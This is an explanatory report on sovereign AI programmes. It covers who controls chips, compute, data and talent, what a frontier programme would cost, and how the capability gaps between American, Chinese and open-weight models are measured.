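# Sovereign AI programmes: who could build advanced AI independently, with what resources and how large a lead

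## What a sovereign AI programme is and why states want one

A sovereign AI programme is an attempt by a state, a group of states or a firm to build and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI) under its own control, so that no outside government or company can withdraw it. Governments brought the phrase into politics, and most definitions still cover only governments. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) used it for a national policy of keeping AI models, infrastructure and data in domestic hands. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) treats sovereignty as a matter of degree and proposes two rough measures of it, the share of the computing power a country uses that is its own and the share of the leading models available to it that are its own. Firms belong in the definition too, because private companies build nearly all of the most capable models today.

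A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as the current versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. It is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set those numbers by training, which means processing huge quantities of text and other data on specialised chips. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. The cost of training doesn't depend on how many people later use the model, but the cost of inference grows with the number of users.

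Most people use a model without having a copy of its weights. They send requests over the internet to machines that the developer controls or rents, and the developer can cut off their access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy, and nobody can revoke copies that have already been downloaded.

Chavez found several motives behind the early national programmes, most often the protection of national languages. Protecting culture is a vaguer aim, but Taiwan provided a concrete example in 2023, when a test model from its national academy told users that National Day was 1 October, the date of China's. Governments also hoped to attract engineers and investment and to gain a seat in negotiations over AI rules. Some feared losing access to foreign models. Australia's national science agency wrote that a home-built model might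 become necessary if foreign ones became too expensive, became unavailable or suddenly changed. That worry looked hypothetical until June 2026, when a United States export order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for every customer in the world (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

### The layers, and who controls them

No country makes an AI system from end to end. From the ground up, the layers look like this:

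- Chipmaking starts with hyperpure polysilicon, which a few producers supply, mainly from the United States, Germany and Japan, according to the World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty*. The US State Department is trying to organise allies around chips and critical minerals through an initiative called Pax Silica, which Brackett (2026), in *Supply chain*, places among the signs that AI supply has become a matter of geopolitics.
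- Electricity is the most local input. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 415 in 2024, with the United States and China responsible for some 80 per cent of the increase, as the Indian news site ABP Live reports in a Hindi explainer on chips and electricity. European industry pays roughly twice the American price for power.
- Chips based on Nvidia's designs supply over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). TSMC in turn needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch circuits with light and cost roughly $380 million each. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes them, with parts from Zeiss and Trumpf that nobody else can supply. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, make most of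 the high-bandwidth memory that each chip also requires.
- Data centres stand mostly in the United States, which has 5,427 of them, more than ten times as many as any other country. Only 32 countries have data centres built for AI at all, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, point out.
- Training data is the least restricted layer, since most of it is public on the internet. The costly part is labelling and annotation by experts, which companies pay for and keep to themselves, as Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, observe.
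- All fifty of the top-ranked general-purpose models come from the United States and China, on a count by the Center for a New American Security that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. They call these two countries producer states.
- People move more freely than machines. Abecassis and colleagues calculate that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The count is generous, because it includes a researcher born in Paris who has spent her whole career in California.

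How quickly a refusal to supply takes effect depends on what is withheld. If the Netherlands withheld lithography machines, chip output would suffer years later, and existing data centres would keep running. An American developer that closes its customers' accounts stops their work the same day. The United States can therefore cut others off fastest, even though it depends on other countries for hardware. It cannot easily end that dependence, because even when all of TSMC's new Arizona plants are operating, their chips will be a generation behind those made in Taiwan.

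### National shares of AI compute

Computing power for AI, or "compute", is usually counted in H100-equivalents: a chip's peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100. According to October 2026 figures in *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, 72 per cent of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China (including the chips China makes itself) and some 18 per cent everywhere else.

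The American share is growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter that relays Epoch's yearly figures, puts it at 60 to 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China received 18 per cent of the chips by number, but many were weaker models. Epoch can track the trade because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan and then pass through customs (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

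Older figures of 75 per cent for the United States, 15 for China and 5 for the European Union still circulate. The American and Chinese figures come from Epoch AI's survey of large chip clusters as of May 2025, which Epoch has since retired. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* estimates that the survey covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's cluster performance. The chart that Abecassis and colleagues drew from it shows about 1.4 million H100-equivalents across the United States, China and the rest of the G7, while Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million.

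The customs-based figures are also incomplete, because smugglers do not declare their shipments honestly. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

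A chip's location also does not determine who uses it, because customers can rent chips from abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave the same caution about the older survey. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China can use 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about 1 million of them through foreign cloud services, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counted rented chips and reached 2.8 million by two independent methods, but claimed confidence only to within a factor of ten. Even the institute, whose total for China is higher, estimates that the United States has roughly sixteen times as much compute for training, so the United States is clearly ahead.

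National shares of AI compute are also a poor guide to who could train a frontier model at short notice. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Most frontier developers rent their chips, and a large part of the world's stock is used for other work. A government that wanted those chips for a national programme would have to buy, lease or commandeer them.

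### Three degrees of independence

The least demanding kind of sovereignty is running someone else's model on one's own machines. Taiwan did this with TAIDE, a $7.4 million project that further trained Meta's open-weight Llama models on Taiwanese government and media text, using the chips of a national computing centre. Nobody abroad can switch TAIDE off, but Meta decides whether to release another open model, and the United States decides whether Taiwan can buy new Nvidia chips when the old ones wear out. Meta's licence for Llama also forbids most military uses. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store lawful copies of the weights and keep the hardware to run them, because access to the next release is a political matter. In July 2026, Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models.

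A state gains more independence by training a useful model of its own. The United Arab Emirates built its Falcon models from scratch, so no foreign developer's licence governs them. But it trained them on Nvidia chips in Amazon's data centres, so an American order could have prevented it from training the next model, even without affecting the finished ones. The Emirates have since secured an agreement with Washington for an enormous data-centre campus, in return for accepting export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. Japan was less exposed to such an order when it trained Fugaku-LLM on a supercomputer with Fujitsu's own processors. A programme can also become more dependent over time. Singapore trained the first version of its SEA-LION model from scratch, then built the second on Llama and the third on Google's Gemma.

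Training at the frontier is the most demanding of all, and only American and Chinese developers do it. Even China still depends on foreign compute. Its developers have narrowed the gap with the Americans, most visibly with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026. But the United States could cut off the foreign cloud services that provide about a fifth of the compute China uses, and the Institute for Progress expects about 65 per cent of China's capacity in 2027 to consist of American-designed chips. Domestic production cannot yet replace this supply. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory its share could be around 1 per cent by 2028. China would keep its existing models after a cut-off, but would develop new ones more slowly.

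### Dependency, weakness and the interdependence reply

Countries with real economic or technical weight but no frontier developer are usually called middle powers. In a blueprint published in November 2025 by the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, Abecassis and colleagues argue that adopting American or Chinese systems makes these countries dependent on a supplier whose government can copy their data, withhold the best capabilities, worsen the terms of trade or end the service. They argue that countries that limit adoption to avoid this become weaker as the producer states pull ahead in productivity, science and military power.

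The blueprint then compares the options. Imported closed models are strong, but access to them can be revoked. Open-weight models reduce the dependence, but they trail the frontier, and the gap could grow if security agencies in the producer states come to see their release as dangerous. National champions duplicate one another's infrastructure and fall behind anyway. That leaves a partnership in which middle powers pool their chips, researchers and data to train frontier models together. Pooling makes sense because training is a fixed cost, which is the same whether one country pays it or ten share it.

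Song and colleagues, writing for the Tony Blair Institute, agree that a country that stays away from the best AI grows weak, and they call this one of the greatest threats to sovereignty. But they reject the idea that relying on foreigners is harmful in itself. They describe sovereignty as the ability to choose and to change course. They argue that a government has to balance control over its systems, access to the best capability, and coherence between its regulatory, industrial and foreign policies, because it cannot maximise all three. They therefore recommend that most countries keep some domestic compute for critical services, negotiate access to frontier AI and focus on using AI well.

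The World Economic Forum article, first published in *Foreign Policy* and giving its author's own view, goes further, calling AI sovereignty a strategic miscalculation. China has spent $150 billion, in part to replicate Dutch lithography, and remains several generations behind. The Netherlands trains no frontier models, yet ASML gives it close to a veto over advanced chipmaking. The article concludes that countries should try to become indispensable at one point in the supply chain.

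The article criticises attempts to own every layer, whereas Abecassis and colleagues want to concentrate on models, so the two disagree less than they seem to. Their partnership would probably keep importing its chips for years. It would therefore replace a dependence that can cause harm overnight with one that causes harm slowly, which is a real gain but well short of independence.

The main question is whether suppliers will keep providing their services when their own governments object. Both the blueprint and the Blair Institute's paper predate June 2026, and the events of that month support the blueprint. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and had strong commercial reasons to continue the service, but the order overrode those reasons within days. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation, where Europe paid for its own system, Galileo,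 because the United States could still deny it the GPS signal in a crisis despite their decades of alliance. Moreover, few countries can make themselves indispensable as the Netherlands has through ASML, and Kenya, for example, has nothing obvious to withhold.

Even so, Woodward and Rogoyski are closer to the Blair Institute on what most states should do. They see no country outside the producer states on a credible path to independent frontier capability, and recommend "managed interdependence", with domestic machines and stored open-weight models as the fallback. Last year's model is good enough for much government work, but it may not be for cyber defence, since attackers may have something better.

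### What to compare, and the candidates

The capability lead is the number of months a rival needs to match what the leader can do today. A negative lead is a lag. A sovereign programme with a six-month lag may be good enough for a tax office but not for an army.

Three other qualities matter to anyone who has to rely on a programme. Responsiveness is how quickly the programme changes course when events or the people it serves require it to. Reliability is how consistently it delivers safe, working systems and uninterrupted access to them. Accountability is whether identified people must explain its decisions, and whether anyone can correct or remove those people.

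The candidates fall into four kinds. Private firms build the most advanced AI now, mostly with other companies' chips. The producer states, the United States and China, have jurisdiction over those firms and could direct them or build AI themselves. Other single states include the Gulf monarchies, which have money and energy, and countries such as Japan and India, which have industry or engineers. International bodies and coalitions, including the partnership that Abecassis and colleagues propose, would have to pool their members' resources.

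## What a frontier programme consumes

Published figures for the cost of an advanced AI model range from a few million dollars to half a trillion dollars. Most of this spread arises because the figures cover three different things.

The final training run produces the released version of a model, and its price covers only the chip time and electricity it used. The cluster is all the chips, servers and networking on which the run took place, and its owner has to pay for all of it even if the run takes only a few months. The programme includes both, plus earlier experiments, failed runs, the models that staff use in their own work, salaries, buildings and the cluster for the next model.

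Epoch AI estimated that only about 10 per cent of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, as longform.social reports. The rest paid for smaller experiments, basic research and generating artificial training data. Epoch AI later found that final runs also took a minority of research computing at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies, so OpenAI's size doesn't explain the pattern.

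### A $6.6 billion run and a $500 billion programme

The Oxford blueprint for a middle-power partnership projects that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading cluster $20.6 billion. Anton Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, puts the cost of a frontier programme for middle powers at about $500 billion over four years, roughly 76 times the projected cost of that training run. Leicht works on AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and wrote in the days after the June 2026 shutdown.

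Abecassis and colleagues reached their figures by extending past trends. For the training run, they started from the $480 million cost of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and multiplied by 2.4 for each year. For the cluster, they started from the $3 billion of hardware behind Grok 3 and multiplied by 1.9 for each year. The run figure excludes staff, and the cluster figure excludes buildings. They warn that the figures cover one run and one build, and that a leading developer may do several of each in a year. They also think no single middle power could keep a whole programme at the frontier, so they disagree with Leicht less than the difference in their figures would suggest.

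The blueprint's projection for cluster costs already looks too low. It put the leading cluster at $5.7 billion in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, xAI's data centre in Memphis, costs $35.8 billion including hardware, according to BGR's *How Much Does It Cost To Build A Data Center?* On Epoch AI's typical split, about two-thirds of that, or some $24 billion, is for computing hardware. The blueprint's projections for cluster and training-run costs are also hard to reconcile. By 2028, a run would cost a third as much as the cluster. Owners write servers off over four to six years, so a run at that price would occupy the whole cluster for more than a year, whereas developers normally train a model in months.

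At the low end, Chinese models such as DeepSeek's R1 are often said to have cost a few million dollars. Leicht accepts that a final training run in 2025 may have cost that little, but calls the figure wildly misleading as a guide to what a programme needs.

### Leicht's budget

Leicht designed his budget for a coalition built around the European Union, Canada and Australia. His lines are:

| Line | Billion dollars | What the money buys |
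|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 | About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, drawing 5–6 gigawatts |
| Political compensation | 80 | Energy subsidies, payments to host regions, dividends for people whom the project harms |
| Staff | 65 | About 3,000 people for four years |
| Company buyouts | 25 | Roughly half the middle powers' AI sector, including teams from firms such as Mistral and Cohere |
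| Rented compute | 25 | Chips to work on until the coalition's own clusters open |
| Energy | 13 | $3 billion of electricity, $10 billion of grid upgrades and power plants |
| Foreign AI agents | 3 | Coding agents from American developers for the first 18 months |
| Total | 486–511 | |

He calls these informed guesses. He says his numbers for chips and data centres "might be off by a lot", though he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude.

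Nearly three-fifths of the money goes on chips and the buildings that hold them. The second-largest budget item does not contribute to the model, and Leicht describes it as in effect a package of bribes to stop voters and member governments from abandoning the project before it produces results. He notes that some governments have considered similar spending anyway. Without that item, the total would be $406–431 billion.

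### Chips

The first line allows $46–60 billion per gigawatt of data centre. Most current estimates are lower:

- Epoch AI estimates $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, $30 billion of it for computing hardware. Cooling and other overheads draw extra power, so the cost per gigawatt of the whole site is lower still.
- Bernstein, an investment research firm, calculated in June 2026 that a gigawatt built with Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, would cost about $47 billion, against $40.5 billion for Blackwell, as Wallstreetcn's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨* (2026) reports.
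- In October Bernstein came down to between $34.6 billion and $39.5 billion, depending on the chip, according to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026). It had cut its price for one rack of 72 Vera Rubin chips from $9.1 million to $7.5 million, mainly after revising its assumptions about memory.
- Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, gave a figure of $50 billion including land and power, in a speech covered by Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*.

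At Bernstein's October prices, 5–6 gigawatts would cost $173–237 billion, which makes Leicht's figure some $60–100 billion too high. Part of the excess is a premium he adds because the coalition would be an inexperienced builder entering a crowded market late.

Leicht also assumed Blackwell chips, but a programme that started now would buy Vera Rubin. On Bernstein's figures, a Vera Rubin rack has 3.5 times the peak computing speed of a Blackwell rack, so about 860,000 of the newer chips would match his 3 million. They would need roughly 3.3 gigawatts and cost about $130 billion, less than half his estimate. But Leicht sized the project to match an American laboratory, and American laboratories are buying Vera Rubin too, so a coalition that built only as much computing power as he listed in June would fall behind them.

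Anthropic's plans are a more direct test, since the company had to disclose them when it filed to go public in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculated that Anthropic's five largest computing contracts will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver, or $412 billion over four years. In the first half of 2026, serving paying customers took at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending, while training, research and internal use took at least 66 per cent. If those shares held, $270–300 billion of the $412 billion would go to uses other than serving paying customers.

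That is almost exactly Leicht's figure, though partly by coincidence. The customers' share will probably grow with sales, and Anthropic's rent includes its providers' running costs and profit. The contracts are also less firm than they look. Anthropic redacted its total, and outside estimates range from at least $518 billion over a decade to as much as $807 billion, depending on which commitments they count, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

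Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and pays more per unit when it needs some sooner. A new programme would have no such orders in place, which is why Leicht sets aside $25 billion to rent capacity. In June he cited Anthropic's payments of $1.25 billion a month for xAI's Colossus cluster. At that rate, $25 billion would last 20 months. The full contract, which includes more capacity, will cost about $3.1 billion a month, and at that rate the money would last eight months. The rent budget could therefore get researchers started, but it could not cover a long delay in building the programme's own clusters.

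No budget can secure the chips if Nvidia has none to spare or the US government forbids the sale. Leicht thinks a ban would be easy to impose because the legal powers exist, the chips come through one American company, and enough American buyers would take them instead. Europe's own plans wouldn't make up the shortfall. The five "gigafactories" that the blueprint relies on were to hold a little over 100,000 chips each, together a sixth of Leicht's total, and most of those chips would also be American.

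### Power and buildings

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected a leading training run in 2030 to need 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear power plants, and a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Leicht's programme would reach about the same size in 2030 if it had started in 2026.

Electricity is a small part of a data centre's cost. Even at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which Bernstein treats as expensive, electricity for a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $1.3 billion a year, while the hardware and buildings lose about $7.9 billion a year in value. Halving the electricity price would reduce the combined cost by only 7 per cent. High European power prices are therefore a weak argument against building in Europe.

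Leicht's allowance of $3 billion is nevertheless too small. At Bernstein's price, it would pay to run 5–6 gigawatts for about five months. Much of the capacity would open late in the four years, so the shortfall is perhaps only $10 billion, or 2% of the $500 billion total.

The time it takes to bring a site into operation matters more than the tariff. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Of the five gigawatt-scale sites due in 2026, Colossus 2 had the most ambitious schedule, aiming to reach a gigawatt in 12 months (Quartz, 2026). Nvidia says it can cut the last step, installation at a prepared site, from six months to as little as 14 days by assembling and testing more of the equipment before delivery, with the first units due in early 2027.

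But the site must be ready first, with power connected. A developer can offer to pay for grid upgrades, as Anthropic has done in the United States, but this may not shorten the queue for a connection. In June 2026 the American energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to explain or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users.

Leicht would spread the coalition's sites across places that still have power available, such as Scandinavia, Australia, Spain, Portugal and France. He points out that Germany, which is not known for quick permits, built liquefied gas terminals within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis. This suggests that a government can build quickly in a crisis, but it is weaker evidence that one could sustain that urgency through a four-year build.

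### Researchers

Leicht plans for about 3,000 staff, somewhat fewer than the frontier companies employ, because the project would have few products to support at first. His staff bill has four parts:

- Seven founders, at about $2.5 billion in total, or some $360 million each. People of this calibre can start frontier companies of their own, so only guarantees on that scale would make them give up the chance.
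- About 150 senior researchers, at $10 billion.
- The wider technical staff, at $40 billion.
- At least $10 billion up front to replace the shares that recruits would forfeit by leaving American companies.

These come to $62.5 billion, which Leicht rounds up to $65 billion. The second item doesn't follow from his assumptions, since 150 people on $5–8 million a year would cost $3–5 billion over four years. The third works out at about $3.3 million a year per person. He justifies that by saying a public project can't offer shares that might multiply in value, so it has to pay in cash what American companies pay in stock.

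Money can bring in individual researchers, but the best ones choose employers partly for who leads the research and how much freedom those leaders have. Leicht doubts they would join a continuation of Mistral or Cohere, which many of them regard as having failed at the frontier. He therefore wants to buy such firms for their teams and data and discard their structures. Meta is often cited as a warning that money and chips are not enough. The blueprint attributes its trouble reaching the frontier in 2025 partly to a shortage of leading researchers, since it had plenty of computing power and data.

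### Unpublished know-how

Frontier developers rarely patent their methods. They keep them as trade secrets, which spread between companies mainly when researchers change jobs. Leicht calls hiring from the leading companies a "somewhat legal" form of industrial espionage, and wants most of the project's engineers to come from those companies.

Epoch's breakdown of OpenAI's spending shows why such recruits are worth so much. If most research spending goes on finding out what works, a programme that hires people who already know can skip many of the failures. If their knowledge let the programme use a tenth fewer chips, it would save nearly $30 billion, about three times what Leicht sets aside to replace their forfeited shares.

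American companies increasingly divide their research into compartments, so each employee knows less of the whole. Leicht also expects AI agents to reduce the need for staff to share information. A researcher hired from one of these companies in 2028 might therefore bring much less knowledge than one hired today for the same money.

### Data

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Leicht's budget has no line for data, which is its most obvious omission. The blueprint gives no price for expert labelling, the costly part of a training set.

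Some of the cost of training data is included in the chip budget, because developers also use existing models to generate data. The blueprint proposes that countries share the cost of expert labelling and offer companies early access to the models in return for their records. Such agreements would determine how much useful data a programme gets, because it can pay for new labelling but can't buy a hospital's or manufacturer's archive unless the owner agrees to sell.

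### AI coding agents

Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, such as writing software and running experiments. Leicht says they already do much of the work inside a frontier developer. A new programme would have none of its own, so he budgets $3 billion to rent American agents for the first 18 months. He expects the programme to produce a rudimentary model within months of its first clusters opening and, if things go well, a frontier model about two years after launch. It would need fewer foreign agents as it built better ones of its own.

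Access to existing American frontier models, for use in developing new ones, is the cheapest budget item but may be the hardest to buy. According to Leicht, Anthropic already restricts the use of its most advanced models for developing rivals. He hopes that OpenAI might sell to the project instead, or that American companies would accept an attractive offer before their government took the project seriously.

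AI companies have a growing incentive to refuse a new programme access to their best agents. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads Anthropic's share prospectus as a plan to have AI build better AI, and as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company that believes this has little reason to help a new competitor at any price. The programme could instead run open-weight models on its own chips, but it would then be trying to catch the leaders with weaker assistants than theirs.

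### What $14 million buys

Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025) calculated in *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* that Brazil or Mexico could train a useful sovereign model for $8–14 million with Nvidia's H100 chips. This is the lowest cost estimate for such a model, about 1/35,000 of Leicht's.

They assumed a total of 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly what DeepSeek used for V3, and found the number of chips with this formula:

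chips = total calculations ÷ (training time in seconds × peak speed of one chip × 0.552)

The last factor is the share of its peak speed that a chip sustains in practice. Halving that share would double the number of chips needed. An H100 has a peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second, so a 90-day run needs about 350 of them and a 150-day run about 210. Malagon and colleagues priced each chip at $33,000 and added 30 per cent for the other components. Electricity cost less than $0.4 million in every case, and no version drew more than 1.5 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial park can supply.

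The study contains two inconsistencies, but neither changes the order of magnitude. Its text gives about 350 chips for the 150-day run, which does not match its own formula. It also says that Brazil's 16 per cent import duty makes the project more expensive there, yet it reports almost identical costs for both countries.

More importantly, the study's cost estimate covers only a small cluster and its electricity, leaving out salaries, expert data, experiments and failed runs. A first attempt would cost more, perhaps several times more. The total would still be tiny by frontier standards, partly because DeepSeek published so much about its method that a follower could skip many of the experiments.

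Malagon and colleagues call the resulting model "strategically sufficient", meaning good enough for teaching, legal reasoning, office work and local languages. By their definition, it could not match the most advanced systems across a wide variety of tasks. Their benchmark, DeepSeek-V3, scored within about ten percentage points of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. A model of that standard could answer a ministry's questions in late 2026, but it could not provide the agents that a frontier programme needs. A few hundred chips would also serve only a limited number of users.

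### Rising frontier costs, falling costs for old capabilities

The cost of building the most advanced models multiplies by between 2 and 3.5 each year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The same improvements that drive up spending on the most advanced models have also made it cheaper, over the same period, to reach any given level of ability.

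Chips are the simplest case. Malagon and colleagues estimate that using the older A100 chip would raise the cost of their model to $19–33 million. The H100 does more than twice as many calculations per dollar, partly because it uses less precise numbers. A country that wants only that model can keep the saving, but a frontier developer spends it on a larger training run because its competitors are doing the same.

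Better algorithms have the same effect. DeepSeek-V3 needed between a sixth and a tenth of the computing power used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Knowledge of what works also spreads, so followers don't have to repeat all of the leaders' failed experiments. Finished models get cheaper to run as well. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Opus 5.5 model cost about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5, because of both lower prices and greater efficiency.

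Reaching a fixed target is therefore much cheaper than keeping up with the frontier. At the blueprint's growth rate of 2.4 times a year, a government that could just afford the leading training run in 2025 and kept the same budget could pay for only a fourteenth of the leading run in 2028.

Growth in training compute may slow. OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although it had usually used about 100 times more with each full generation. Epoch AI expects training runs to start growing again, but perhaps not for long. Investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that building computing capacity still faster would require dramatic economic changes. A slowdown would help latecomers, because their money would buy computing power closer to what the leaders have. Leicht does not count on a slowdown. He expects a first frontier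 model to help the coalition for about three months, and governments to keep subsidising the project after that.

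## How a capability lead is measured and lost

A capability lead is the time a rival still needs to catch up, so nobody can measure it directly. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls this the forward-looking gap. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader first had the follower's current ability. Nearly all published figures are backward-looking. The two gaps are equal while the lag stays constant, so a past lag is a fair forecast only if neither side's rate of progress changes.

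### Months, index points and effective compute

To measure a lag in months, analysts take the follower's score on a test and find the date when a leading model first reached it. This measure is easy to understand, but it misses sudden jumps. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026, using an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag does not reflect that nine-point gap.

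The second measure is points on a combined index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges the results of many tests into one scale. In Epoch AI's table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, a rise of about 1.5 points a month. The best score rose more slowly, by about one point a month, between OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

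The third measure is the ratio of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A developer with five times its rival's training compute, and algorithms that need half as much compute for the same result, has ten times the effective compute. Suppose that the leader's training compute grows fivefold each year and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Its effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, or about 25 per cent a month. On those assumptions the three measures convert as follows:

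| Lead in months | ECI points | Ratio of effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4–6 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7–10 | 5 |
| 10 | 10–15 | 10 |
| 13 | 13–20 | 19 |

Real gaps don't match the table exactly. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, according to Epoch AI, while the table gives 4 to 6 points for a four-month gap. When a leader releases a much better model, the gap in points widens immediately, but the gap in months grows only as time passes. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out about eight months apart, so a follower four months behind might need closer to eight months to catch up.

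Percentages get the most headlines but are the least useful way to express a gap. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* cites a gap of 2.7 per cent for March 2026. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from Chinese state media, gave around 3 per cent in October and called it the lowest on record, so the two figures must rest on different tests. On the ECI, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 6 per cent below Gemini 3 Pro on its release in December 2025. o3 had already beaten DeepSeek-V3.2's score in April, so that 6 per cent gap corresponded to a lag of more than seven months.

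### The latest gaps

Among the top American firms, the gaps are about as large as the measurement error. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led Epoch AI's table in late 2025 with 154.0, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 152.0 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.9. The four points between first and third place amount to a lead of three or four months, but the two models' plausible ranges overlap. The leader also changes often. By the central estimates, the lead passed from OpenAI to xAI in July 2025, back to OpenAI in August and to Google in November. By July 2026, Anthropic ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index and OpenAI second, according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

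Whether China has ever led depends on the measure. Stanford's 2026 AI Index reports that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American system that February. On the ECI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. The disagreement over R1 is smaller than it seems, because R1 scored 139.3 on the ECI and OpenAI's o3-mini, released eleven days later, scored 141.0, again with overlapping ranges. R1 could have tied the best American model on one test and still trailed slightly on the ECI, which is a broader index.

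Epoch AI puts China's average lag since 2023 at seven months, ranging from four to 14. Later estimates are about six and a half months (80,000 Hours, *China’s AI runs on American chips*) and three to six months (Hindustan Times, *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*). China's position changes with each release. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, after four American companies released new models. In November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that the lag could reach nine months.

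The gap between open-weight and closed models overlaps with the Chinese one, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The open-weight gap also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists, among other findings, a lag of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Both estimates date from autumn 2026 and exceed the four-month general average from the spring.

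The most careful comparison has been of cyber capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from jobs for a technically minded beginner to problems that need ten years' experience. It also had the models attack simulated networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, matched closed models released four months before it on the short tasks and nearly seven months before it on the networks. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

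The gap did narrow, but that was before open-weight developers had a model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These two closed models produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has recorded, and AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested GLM-5.2 and judged it probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. This is consistent with GLM-5.2 being four months behind, because closed models improved so much in those four months.

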